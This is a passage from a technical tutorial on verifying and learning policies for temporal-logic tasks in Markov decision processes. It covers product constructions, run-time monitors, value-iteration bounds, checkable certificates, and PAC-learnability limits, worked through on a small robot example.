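- $V(s,q) \ge \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V(s', \delta(q, L(s')))$ for every non-accepting $q$ and every available action $a$.

The argument about $W$ also applies here, so every $V$ that meets these constraints is, in every state, at least the highest satisfaction probability. These probabilities also meet the constraints, so they are the minimum. Linear programs are solvable in time polynomial in their size.

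In the example, write $x$, $y$ and $z$ for the values of (start, $q_0$), (yellow, $q_1$) and (start, $q_1$). The dead ends get 0 and the accepting state gets 1. The actions give these constraints:

- search from (start, $q_0$): $x \ge 0.5y + 0.5x$, so $x \ge y$;
- cross from (yellow, $q_1$): $y \ge 0.8$;
- back from (yellow, $q_1$): $y \ge z$;
- search from (start, $q_1$): $z \ge 0.5y + 0.5z$, so $z \ge y$;
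- shortcut from (start, $q_1$): $z \ge 0.9$.

The shortcut from (start, $q_0$) only requires $x \ge 0$. The smallest solution is $x = y = z = 0.9$. The agent attains this value by searching until it finds yellow, going back and then taking the shortcut.

To evaluate a given policy, one replaces the maximum in the equations with the average over the policy's choices. If the policy uses memory beyond the DFA state, the state must include that memory too. Lacerda and colleagues point out that checking a policy is usually much faster than finding one, because a fixed policy reaches fewer states. Using a minimum instead of the maximum gives the lowest satisfaction probability over all policies.

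### Two ways to get the wrong policy from the right equations

The values alone do not always determine a good policy. In (start, $q_1$), the shortcut and searching both have value 0.9, because both outcomes of searching have value 0.9. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of searching, and goes back whenever it reaches yellow, always picks an action with the highest value but never reaches red, so its satisfaction probability is 0. To avoid this, a planner can keep the action that first produced a state's value and replace it only if another action is strictly better. The algorithm of Lacerda and colleagues applies this rule to the probability of success and breaks ties by progress towards the goal, then by expected cost.

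Discounting causes a different error. Li and Fu remark that practitioners often maximise a discounted satisfaction probability, in which each step of delay multiplies the reward by a factor γ below 1. At (yellow, $q_1$), crossing is worth 0.8, and going back to take the shortcut is worth 0.9γ. If γ is less than 8/9, the agent crosses, so its true satisfaction probability is 0.8 and it misses a threshold of 0.85 that it could have met.

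A larger γ restores the right policy, but the discounted value still understates the satisfaction probability. With γ = 0.95, the agent does go back, and its satisfaction probability is 0.9, but the discounted value at (start, $q_0$) is only about 0.77. A supervisor who compared this value with ν = 0.85 would reject a policy that meets the threshold.

### How much memory the agent needs

In a finite product MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy, which chooses one action for each pair $(s,q)$, always attains the highest probability of reaching an accepting state. In the original MDP, the agent can follow this policy by running the DFA alongside and using its state as memory. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2018) describes the policy as memoryless in the product and finite-memory in the MDP, with $|Q|$ modes. For F(yellow ∧ F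 red), the task is over in $q_2$, so the agent only has to distinguish $q_0$ from $q_1$ by remembering whether it has visited yellow.

Without that memory, the agent has to treat every visit to start alike. There are four deterministic memoryless policies:

| At start | At yellow | Satisfaction probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| search | cross | 0.8 |
| search | back | 0 |
| shortcut | cross | 0 |
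| shortcut | back | 0 |

The best of them reaches 0.8. A random choice can partly replace memory. Suppose the agent searches with probability $x$ whenever it is at start, takes the shortcut otherwise, and always goes back from yellow. If $x < 1$, it eventually takes the shortcut, so its probability of success after visiting yellow is 0.9. Let $p$ be its satisfaction probability from the beginning. An immediate shortcut contributes nothing, so

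$$p = x\,(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5\,p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{0.45x}{1 - 0.5x}.$$

The table also shows the average number of transitions until the agent has taken the shortcut.

| $x$ | Satisfaction probability | Average transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.736 | 14.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 149.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.898 | 1,499.5 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

The satisfaction probability approaches 0.9 as $x$ approaches 1, but at $x = 1$ it drops to 0 because the agent never takes the shortcut. No memoryless policy attains 0.9. If the agent ever takes the shortcut at start, it may do so before it has visited yellow. If it never takes the shortcut, it can reach red only by crossing, which succeeds with probability at most 0.8.

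So for ν = 0.9, whether any policy meets the threshold depends on which policies are allowed. For ν = 0.85, a memoryless policy with $x = 0.99$ is enough, but it takes about 150 transitions on average. An agent that remembers whether it has visited yellow takes four on average: two to search, one to step back and one for the shortcut. The DFA state records whether the agent has visited yellow, so the agent needs no other memory.

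With a single formula and no other objective, an agent with this memory never gains from choosing actions at random. Randomizing can help when the supervisor sets two thresholds at once or when information has a cost, as in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### How large the product becomes

The product has at most $|S| \times |Q|$ states, and at most $|Q|$ times as many transitions as the MDP. The linear program has one variable per product state and one main constraint per product state and action. The computation therefore takes time polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the DFA. It can still take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the DFA can be that large.

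The growth is clearest when tasks can be done in any order. Faruq and colleagues plan for two robots on a map with 30 locations, where each task is to visit one location. They consider the robots one after the other instead of modelling all their joint positions. Their model has 480 states for three tasks, 1,920 for five, 7,680 for seven and 30,720 for nine. Each additional task doubles the number of states, as it does in the DFA for such goals. The computation took 0.09 seconds for three tasks and 4.4 seconds for nine. For nine tasks, a model of all joint positions had 460,800 states and took 54 minutes.

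In many applications, the environment contributes more to the size of the product than the formula does. Lacerda and colleagues found that the DFA was negligibly small compared with the product in their simulated office, even when the robot had to visit many rooms. The MDP grew exponentially with the number of rooms, because each door adds a variable that records whether the robot has found it open, found it closed or not checked it yet.

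The delivery robot in Milton Keynes shows roughly how much computation a real task needs. The building covered more than 2,000 square metres, and the robot's map had 94 locations and four doors that somebody had to hold open. The formula had the form F(α ∧ F β), the same as "yellow, then red". The MDP had 10,976 states and 31,624 transitions, and the product had 16,672 states and 48,040 transitions. A DFA for this pattern needs three states, so the product could have had almost 33,000 states, but about half of them were unreachable and the planner never had to build them. Building the model, computing the policy and converting it into a program for the robot took less than 7 seconds in total, which was fast enough for the robot to plan while in operation.

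## What a finite-horizon check can show

A satisfaction probability is defined over infinite runs, but every check stops after a finite number $n$ of transitions, called its horizon. A supervisor can watch a single run for $n$ transitions and see whether the agent has completed the task. A supervisor that has the MDP can also calculate the probability that the agent completes the task within $n$ transitions and compare it with the threshold ν.

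### Three verdicts on a single run

A run-time monitor reads the labels of a run as they arrive. After each label, it gives one of three verdicts:

- success, if the labels so far form a good prefix;
- failure, if they form a bad prefix;
- undecided, if they form neither.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced this three-valued reading of LTL. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, stress that "undecided" is not a third truth value. The infinite run either satisfies or violates the formula, but the labels so far do not settle which. The other two verdicts are final, because every extension of a good prefix is good, and likewise for bad prefixes. The monitor automata in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) therefore never leave a state with a final verdict.

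The DFA for a co-safe formula already contains such a monitor. Its accepting state means success, any state that cannot reach it means failure, and all other states mean undecided. For F(yellow ∧ F red), $q_2$ means success, $q_0$ and $q_1$ mean undecided, and there is no failure state. For the stricter formula (¬red U yellow) ∧ F(yellow ∧ F red), the DFA has a fourth state, which means failure. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a doubly exponential monitor size for arbitrary LTL formulas, the same as the worst case for co-safe formulas.

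A monitor cannot compute the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first label, F red, F ¬red and F ¬yellow are all undecided. Yet F red ∨ F ¬red is already a success, because every trace satisfies it, while F red ∨ F ¬yellow is undecided. Amjad and colleagues avoid this by giving each formula two sets of prefixes, those that confirm it and those that refute it, and combining these sets instead of the verdicts. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

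### Which formulas get a final verdict

Amjad and colleagues also arrange formulas into classes by how much a monitor can achieve. The table adapts these classes to the propositions of the four-state example.

| What a monitor can achieve | Example |
| --- | --- |
| a final verdict on every trace | yellow ∧ X yellow |
| a final verdict stays possible after every prefix | F red |
| a final verdict is possible at first, but some prefixes rule it out | G F red ∨ X yellow |
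| never a final verdict | G F red |

Only finitary formulas belong in the first row. All co-safe formulas satisfy the condition in the second row, because every finite observation can be extended to a good prefix or a bad prefix. For F red, which has no bad prefix, the monitor can report success but never failure. In the third row, the monitor reports success if the second label contains yellow. Otherwise, the formula is true only if G F red holds, which no finite observation can determine.

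These results assume that runs never end. Amjad and colleagues note that if runs may end, the only properties with a final verdict on every trace are those that always hold or never hold.

Some monitors replace "undecided" with a provisional verdict, which treats the run as if it ended now. For an undecided co-safe formula, the provisional verdict is always "false", so it adds no information. For formulas such as G F on ("the light is on again and again"), it can be arbitrary. If the light blinks forever, the provisional verdict depends only on whether the light was on when the observation stopped.

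### What a monitor gains from knowing the MDP

Good and bad prefixes take into account every sequence of labels, including those that the MDP cannot produce. A monitor that knows the MDP can ignore the impossible ones. It follows the run in the product MDP and reports failure as soon as the run enters a state from which no policy can reach acceptance. For F(yellow ∧ F red), the two monitors give these verdicts:

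| Run so far | Formula only | Formula and MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start, yellow, red | success | success |
| start, red | undecided | failure |
| start, trap | undecided | failure |
| start, start, start | undecided | undecided |

The monitor can report the failure in the third row only if its input includes the agent's state or a label such as "trapped", because the states trap and start both have the empty label.

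Knowledge of the MDP can also justify reporting success earlier, for example for F G red as soon as the agent enters red. These additional verdicts are only as reliable as the model. If somebody can rescue the robot from the stairwell, a failure reported when it enters that trap may be wrong. A success based on the formula alone does not depend on the model in this way.

No fixed horizon is enough for every run, even with this extra knowledge. For any $n$, the first $n$ searches all fail with probability $0.5^n$, and the agent is then back at start and can still succeed. The example therefore shows that the formula is not finitary.

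The fraction of runs still undecided depends on the policy. Under "search until yellow, then cross", a run is undecided after $n$ transitions if the agent is still at start or has just reached yellow. Each case has probability $0.5^n$, so the total is $2^{1-n}$, or 1 in 512 after ten transitions. Under "always search at start and always go back from yellow", every run stays undecided forever. A supervisor who counts undecided runs as failures is checking a different formula, one with a deadline of $n$ transitions.

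### The best probability within $n$ steps

For the whole MDP, value iteration gives $V_n$, the highest probability of reaching acceptance within $n$ transitions. In the four-state example with F(yellow ∧ F red), an agent at yellow with one transition left should cross, which succeeds with probability 0.8. With two or more left, it should go back and take the shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.9.

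From start, the agent needs at least two transitions, and $V_2 = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. For larger horizons, the first search either finds yellow with at least two transitions left or leaves the agent at start with one transition fewer:

$$V_{n+1} = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5\,V_n \qquad (n \ge 2).$$

The distance from 0.9 therefore halves with every additional transition, which gives

$$V_n = 0.9 - 2^{1-n} \qquad (n \ge 2).$$

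| $n$ | Best probability of success within $n$ transitions | Confirms ν = 0.8? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 0.65 | no |
| 4 | 0.775 | no |
| 5 | 0.8375 | yes |

Five transitions are therefore enough to confirm the threshold 0.8.

We cannot confirm ν = 0.9 at any finite horizon, because every $V_n$ is below 0.9. No policy achieves ν = 0.95, but the $V_n$ cannot show this because they are only lower bounds.

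The best policy for a deadline depends on how many steps remain. An agent that always goes back from yellow succeeds within five transitions with probability only 0.7875, because it runs out of time if it first reaches yellow on the fourth transition. The best policy for five transitions crosses in that case. If the supervisor then lifts the deadline and the agent acts optimally from then on, this policy has a satisfaction probability of 0.89375, slightly below the 0.9 of the agent that always goes back.

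Deadlines can also make planning harder. According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), finding an optimal policy for a given horizon is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. This applies when the horizon is given in binary as part of the input, since a few digits can represent a huge number of steps. Without a deadline, the linear program can be solved in polynomial time.

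### Upper bounds and end components

In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) state the threshold problem for co-safe formulas as finding a policy that meets the threshold ν or proving that none exists. A lower bound can show that a policy meets ν, but proving that none does requires an upper bound. They compute both for systems with continuous states, where the bounds must also account for the error from replacing the system with a simpler model.

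Running value iteration from above gives an upper bound. It starts with the value 0 at dead ends and 1 at all other states, then applies the optimality equations repeatedly. After $n$ rounds, each state's value is the highest probability of avoiding dead ends for $n$ transitions.

In the example, this value stays at 1 because an agent that searches for yellow, goes back and searches again never enters a corridor, so it never reaches a dead end. The agent also never completes the task, but this does not lower the value.

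The cause is an end component, a set of states with chosen actions where a policy can stay forever and reach every state in the set. Here it consists of (start, $q_1$) with the action search and (yellow, $q_1$) with the action back. This component causes the circular reasoning described earlier. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) notes that iteration from above can converge to a wrong solution only if there are end components.

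Merging the component into a single state fixes this. The merged state keeps shortcut and cross, the actions that lead out of the component, and loses search and back. The highest satisfaction probability doesn't change, because the agent can move from any state of the component to any other with probability 1 and so can use every exit wherever it enters. Merging removes only the option of staying forever, which has satisfaction probability 0 here. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the general result.

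The merged state has the value 0.9 after one round, because the shortcut is its best action. Let $U_n$ be the upper bound for the initial state (start, $q_0$). Then $U_1 = 1$, and each later round gives

$$U_{n+1} = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5\,U_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad U_n = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 2^{1-n}.$$

Iteration from 0 on the merged model gives lower bounds of $0.9 - 0.9 \times 2^{1-n}$, which are slightly higher than $V_n$ because moves inside the component no longer take time. These are still lower bounds on the satisfaction probability, but not on the probability of meeting a deadline.

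| $n$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.7875 | 0.9125 |
| 5 | 0.84375 | 0.90625 |

At $n = 2$, the upper bound is 0.95, so it does not rule out a policy that meets the threshold of 0.95. At $n = 3$, the bound is 0.925, so no policy can meet the threshold.

Merging is necessary only for the highest satisfaction probability. For the lowest, it is enough to find the states from which some policy is certain to avoid success and set their values to 0. The equations then have only one solution, as Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues note in their work on certificates (below).

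### Interval iteration and its successors

Interval iteration runs both sequences at once and stops when they are close enough. *Reachability in MDPs* presents it as a solution to a basic weakness of value iteration, which had no known stopping rule with a guaranteed error bound. In *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, Haddad and Monmege (2018) extend the method to MDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in given intervals.

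Value iteration commonly stops when the values hardly change, but they can still be far from correct. Suppose each search found yellow with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5. The highest satisfaction probability would still be 0.9, but the lower bound for the initial state would rise by less than 0.001 per round. A program that stops when no value changes by more than 0.001 would stop after three rounds and report about 0.0017. With interval iteration, the bounds would still be almost 1 apart then. Bringing them within 0.001 of each other would take about 6,900 rounds.

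In *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), interval iteration stops when the upper and lower bounds on each state's value differ by less than $2\varepsilon$, so their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the original example needs 20 rounds.

Sound value iteration, which the same paper introduces, uses the numbers from below more cleverly. Consider a fixed policy, and suppose that from some state it succeeds within $k$ steps with probability $a$ and is still undecided with probability $b < 1$. If every undecided run returned to that state and tried again, the total probability of success would be

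$$a + ba + b^2a + \ldots = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

The largest such ratio over all undecided states is an upper bound on their values, and the smallest is a lower bound. After two steps in the merged example, the policy that searches and then takes the shortcut has $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.5$ at start, and $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$ in the merged state. Both ratios are 0.9, so the bounds meet. For a whole MDP, the method must also account for the choice of actions, and the bounds rarely meet so soon.

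*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) instead computes values from below, guesses slightly higher ones and checks whether the guess is an upper bound. The check applies the optimality equations once, and the guess passes if no value increases. In the unmerged example, suppose the guess is 0.94 for the three states in which the agent has a choice. Searching and going back give 0.94 again, and the corridors give at most 0.9, so the guess passes and rules out ν = 0.95. Iteration from 1 never reaches this guess.

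Probabilistic model checkers use value iteration more than any other method because it is fast and scales well, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021). In *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) compare its variants with policy iteration and linear programming. They note that linear programming takes polynomial time, whereas the other methods generally need exponential time in the worst case. In their tests on three benchmark sets with two model checkers, the other methods still performed better. They conclude that value iteration, including the optimistic variant, is a sensible default and that other algorithms are preferable in specific settings.

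### When the threshold equals the value

If ν is exactly the highest satisfaction probability, interval iteration may never decide the question. In the example with ν = 0.9, the lower bound always stays below 0.9 and the upper bound above it. Binary floating-point arithmetic adds another difficulty because it cannot represent 0.9 exactly.

Exact methods calculate with fractions instead. Policy iteration starts with some policy, solves the linear equations for its values and then switches to better actions. Suppose it starts with search at (start, $q_0$), cross at (yellow, $q_1$) and shortcut at (start, $q_1$). The values are 4/5, 4/5 and 9/10. Going back from yellow is worth 9/10, so policy iteration switches from cross to back. All three values are then 9/10, no action is strictly better, and the method stops. The policy meets the threshold, which requires a value of at least 9/10.

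The linear program also gives the exact value if the solver uses fractions. A third option is to round the result of interval iteration. If the transition probabilities are fractions, so is the value, and one can calculate an upper bound $d$ on its denominator. Two different fractions with denominators of at most $d$ differ by at least $1/d^2$, so an interval narrower than that contains only one candidate. Haddad and Monmege improved the bound on the number of iterations this takes, but $d$ can be enormous.

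In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) say that the most efficient exact method in practice is policy iteration that solves the linear equations exactly. They add that most tools avoid exact arithmetic because the fractions can grow very large and an approximate answer is usually enough.

### Certificates that anyone can check

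A supervisor may receive a probability from a program it does not trust. The program could contain a bug, use an unsound stopping rule or round in the wrong direction. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore let the program supply a certificate, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check.

A certificate for an upper bound on the highest satisfaction probability gives each product state $s$ a value $x(s)$ between 0 and 1. The bound holds if these values satisfy the constraints of the linear program, whether or not the product has end components.

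A lower bound needs more. It is not enough that every state has some action that keeps the average value at least as high, because the false values of 1 for start and yellow pass this test. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank $r(s)$, which limits the number of steps to acceptance along some path that uses only such actions. Every state with a positive value must have a finite rank. In the example, this certificate proves both bounds:

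| Product state | Value $x$ | Rank $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start, $q_0$) | 0.9 | 3 |
| (yellow, $q_1$) | 0.9 | 2 |
| (start, $q_1$) | 0.9 | 1 |
| (red, $q_2$) | 1 | 0 |
| dead ends | 0 | ∞ |

From (start, $q_1$), the shortcut keeps the average value at 0.9 and can reach acceptance in one step. From (yellow, $q_1$), going back keeps the value at 0.9 and leads to a state of rank 1. From (start, $q_0$), searching can lead to yellow. For the false value of 1, only search and back keep the average, and they never lead to acceptance. The ranks would therefore have to be infinite, so the certificate fails.

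One pass through the table confirms ν = 0.9 and rules out every higher threshold. Value iteration could not do this in any number of rounds. Checking the certificate takes only a few additions and comparisons per state, though finding it may be hard.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to the model checker Storm and wrote a checker for them, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. They allowed each computation 15 minutes and required the lower and upper bounds to differ by at most one part in a million. Exact policy iteration and their best version of interval iteration together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, and each solved many that the other could not.

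Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. An error in the last digit is enough to violate one of the inequalities. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up helped. Mixing each new value with the old one also helped, since it makes the iteration less sensitive to rounding, though slower.

Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary computation with exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. MDPs with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the time limit. The verified checker handled most MDPs with up to a million states within 30 seconds.

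The standard benchmark set contained no models with non-trivial end components, so a program that mishandled them could have passed. The researchers therefore added 71 models from other sources. Their proof does not cover the step that builds the MDP from its description, so a certificate guarantees the probability only for the MDP that the checker receives, which may differ from the one the designer intended.

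An alternative is to verify the algorithm itself. *Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration* (2025) does this for interval iteration, from the mathematical definition down to the executable code. The code is now part of the model checker mcsta, where earlier work had already replaced the search for end components with a verified version. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to several formulas with separate thresholds. The method covers all of LTL and includes certificates for the end components.

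### How fast a fixed policy reaches a decision

If the agent's policy is known, the supervisor can get an upper bound on the satisfaction probability without merging anything. A run has succeeded once it reaches acceptance and has failed once it enters a state from which this policy can no longer reach acceptance. After $n$ transitions, the probability that the run has succeeded is a lower bound, and adding the probability that it is still undecided gives the upper bound.

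For "search until yellow, then cross", the bounds are

$$0.8 - 0.8 \times 2^{1-n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 + 0.2 \times 2^{1-n}.$$

A check of this policy refutes ν = 0.85 at $n = 4$ and confirms ν = 0.75 at $n = 5$.

For a policy that is memoryless on the product MDP, a general bound on the undecided probability follows from two numbers: the number $N$ of undecided states and the smallest positive probability $p$ of any transition under the policy. The bound requires that the policy can reach a decided state from every undecided one. This always holds under the definition of failure above, because a state from which the policy cannot reach acceptance already counts as failed.

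1. From any undecided state, take a shortest path to a decided state. It visits no undecided state twice, so it has at most $N$ transitions.
2. Each transition has probability at least $p$, so the run follows this path with probability at least $p^N$.
3. The run therefore remains undecided for $N$ steps with probability at most $1 - p^N$, whatever undecided state it started from.
4. The same argument applies to each further block of $N$ steps, because the policy depends only on the current product state.

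After $k$ blocks, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{undecided after } kN \text{ steps}) \le (1 - p^N)^k.$$

The bound approaches 0 as $k$ grows, so the lower and upper bounds for a fixed policy always converge.

In practice, the bound is usually far too loose. For "search until yellow, go back, take the shortcut", there are $N = 3$ undecided states, and $p = 0.1$ is the probability of falling into the trap on the shortcut. The bound guarantees an undecided probability below 1% only after 4,603 blocks, or 13,809 steps. The true undecided probability after $n \ge 2$ steps is $2^{2-n}$, which falls below 1% after nine steps.

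The difference arises because the argument counts only one path and treats each of its transitions as the least likely one in the model. In this example, the path goes from start to yellow, back to start and along the shortcut. Following the shortcut to either end decides the run, so the path to a decision has probability 0.5, but the bound uses $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The lowest probability of a decision within three steps is 0.5, and using it in the same argument gives a bound of $0.5^k$, so seven blocks, or 21 steps, are enough.

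However, the bound cannot be much better without more information than $N$ and $p$. Suppose a robot has to pass 20 doors in a row. Each door is open with probability 0.5 on every attempt, and a closed door sends the robot back to the first. The robot needs about 2.1 million attempts on average. Its satisfaction probability is 1, but its probability of succeeding within 1,000 attempts is less than 0.001. A supervisor who checks only the first 1,000 attempts has almost no evidence that the policy works, even with exact arithmetic and a correct model.

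The bound requires only the number of undecided states, a positive lower limit on $p$ and the assurance that the policy can always reach a decision. The sharper calculations require the individual transition probabilities.

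## When the transition probabilities are unknown

The calculations so far used the exact transition probabilities $T$. A robot in a new building does not know $T$, and neither does a supervisor checking the robot without a model of the building. Both know the states, actions and labels, but they have to rely on samples, which they get by trying an action and seeing where it leads.

### What a learner has to guarantee

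Samples can mislead, so no learner can promise to find the best policy every time. The usual standard is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It allows an error ε in the satisfaction probability and a probability δ of missing even that. After $N$ sampled transitions, the learner must output a policy π with

$$\Pr\big(\Pr{}^{\pi}(\varphi) \ge \Pr{}^{\max}(\varphi) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

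The outer probability is over the samples, and the inner one is over the runs of the learned policy. The learner must achieve this for every ε above 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, in every finite MDP. $N$ may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

In the four-state example with F(yellow ∧ F red), a learner with ε = 0.05 has to discover that going back from yellow is better than crossing, because crossing falls 0.1 short of the maximum. With ε = 0.15, either route is good enough.

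Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied. The formulas F red, F(yellow ∧ F red) and ¬unsafe U goal are co-safe but not finitary, so no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for any of them in all MDPs. This holds even for a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state, which has more freedom than an agent that must act from its current state or return to the initial state.

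### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two MDPs, $M_1$ and $M_2$, with three states $g$, $h$ and $q$. The agent starts at $g$, can never leave $h$ or $q$, and has the task F h.

| Action at $g$ | In $M_1$ | In $M_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | $h$ with probability $p$, otherwise $g$ | $q$ with probability $p$, otherwise $g$ |
| $a_2$ | $q$ with probability $p$, otherwise $g$ | $h$ with probability $p$, otherwise $g$ |

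An agent that always takes the right action reaches $h$ with probability 1, however small $p$ is, while one that always takes the wrong action never reaches it.

As long as every sampled transition leads back to $g$, the two MDPs produce identical data. $N$ samples include an exit from $g$ with probability at most $1 - (1-p)^N$. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 10{,}000$, this is about 1%, so the learner almost always has to guess. The argument then goes as follows:

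1. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in $M_1$ and $M_2$ add up to 1. The run leaves $g$ sooner or later, and the action it takes at that moment leads to $h$ in exactly one of the two MDPs.
2. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both. If ε is below 1/2, a policy can therefore be within ε of the best in only one of them.
3. If the data contain no exit from $g$, the learner outputs a good policy with probability at most 1/2 in at least one of the MDPs.
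4. In that MDP, the learner fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. This must not exceed δ, so $N \ge \log(2\delta)/\log(1-p)$.

For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.6 million samples if $p = 10^{-6}$ and 1.6 billion if $p = 10^{-9}$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no $N$ chosen in advance is enough for every $p$.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every non-finitary formula by replacing the three states with chains of suitably labeled states. For a formula that is co-safe but not finitary, they use a trace that violates the formula but has no bad prefix, such as the infinite sequence of empty sets for F red. They label the states around $g$ and $q$ with this trace, and the states around $h$ with a continuation that satisfies the formula. A run then satisfies the formula if and only if it reaches $h$.

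A small change to the four-state example has the same effect. Suppose that searching leads to yellow with probability $a$, to the trap with probability $b$, and otherwise back to start. An agent that always searches reaches yellow with probability $a/(a+b)$. For $a = 10^{-6}$, this probability is 1 if $b = 0$ and 0.5 if $b = 10^{-6}$, so an error of $10^{-6}$ in $b$ halves the satisfaction probability. When $b = 10^{-6}$, a learner that searches 10,000 times has a 98% chance of reaching neither yellow nor the trap.

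### Why a deadline restores the guarantee

Such rare transitions hardly matter when the agent has a deadline. If it has to reach $h$ within 100 steps and $p = 10^{-6}$, even the right action succeeds with probability only 0.0001, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most 0.0001. A transition that makes a real difference within 100 steps is common enough to show up in a reasonable number of samples.

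For the positive half of their theorem, Yang and colleagues build the product of the MDP and the DFA and give a reward of 1 when the DFA first accepts. They then apply a known learning algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. Leaving out logarithmic factors other than the one in δ, it needs on the order of

$$\left(\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2\,|A|\,H^4}{\varepsilon}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

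samples, where $|S|$ is the number of product states. This number can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the PAC definition treats the formula as fixed.

A designer can therefore make F(yellow ∧ F red) learnable by adding a deadline, but must choose its length. In the four-state example, where a search succeeds half the time, a deadline of eight transitions is enough to come within 0.01 of the maximum of 0.9. If searches succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the same deadline would make the task nearly impossible, and a designer who does not know $T$ cannot tell which case applies.

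### Testing existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the number of samples that learning algorithms need in practice depends on $p$. They tested 15 algorithms, each combining one of five published ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with one of three standard learning methods. They used two environments. The first was the pair of MDPs above, with five values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. The second was a grid world in which some cells trap the agent and the rest hold it in place with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. They repeated each setting many times and recorded how often the learned policy's satisfaction probability was within 0.1 of the best possible.

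For every $p$, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the number needed to reach 90% increased steeply as $p$ fell. The theoretical minimum for 90% is 16 samples at $p = 0.1$ and about 1,600 at $p = 0.001$. The researchers had also adjusted the algorithms' settings so that every algorithm would converge within 100,000 steps, which requires checking the results against the true MDP.

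Rajeev Alur and colleagues concurrently proved a similar result, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Yang and colleagues point out that this requires only one safety formula that cannot be learned, so other non-finitary formulas might still be learnable. Their own theorem gives a counterexample for every non-finitary formula.

### Checking a policy from samples

A supervisor with a finished policy has an easier problem, at least if the threshold is below 1 and the policy meets it. A run that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix, so the supervisor can watch many runs for a fixed number of steps and count the successes. Suppose that "search until yellow, go back, take the shortcut" succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs of 20 transitions each. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. With 99% confidence,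 the satisfaction probability is at least

$$0.9 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.852.$$

This confirms ν = 0.85 without any assumption about $T$.

Showing that a policy misses a threshold is much harder. The other 100 runs may have ended in the trap, but the supervisor cannot conclude from samples that the trap has no exit. If the trap led back to start with probability $10^{-6}$, the agent could try again each time it got out, and the policy would succeed with probability 1. The samples alone therefore give no upper bound below 1.

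A threshold of exactly 1 cannot be confirmed either. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies this case for a fixed policy. Its certificate is a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step until the agent reaches the target. For the policy "always search" and the formula F yellow, assigning 2 to start and 0 to yellow gives such a certificate, because the average after one search is 1. If a search succeeded with probability $p$ instead of 0.5, the average would be $2(1-p)$, which is below 2 for every positive $p$.

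So the certificate tolerates large errors in $p$ but depends on whether the transition to yellow exists. Until the supervisor has seen that transition, the data are also consistent with $p = 0$. Akshay and colleagues use a three-state MDP of this kind to prove that no number of samples that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP is enough, either to find a certificate or to check one that somebody else proposes.

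### A known lower bound on the probabilities

Both problems become solvable if the learner knows a lower bound $p_{\min} > 0$ on the probability of every possible transition. If it tries an action $n$ times, it misses a given possible outcome with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. The smallest transition probability in the four-state example is 0.1, so 44 tries are enough to see any given outcome with probability at least 99%. For $p_{\min} = 10^{-6}$, this takes about 4.6 million tries.

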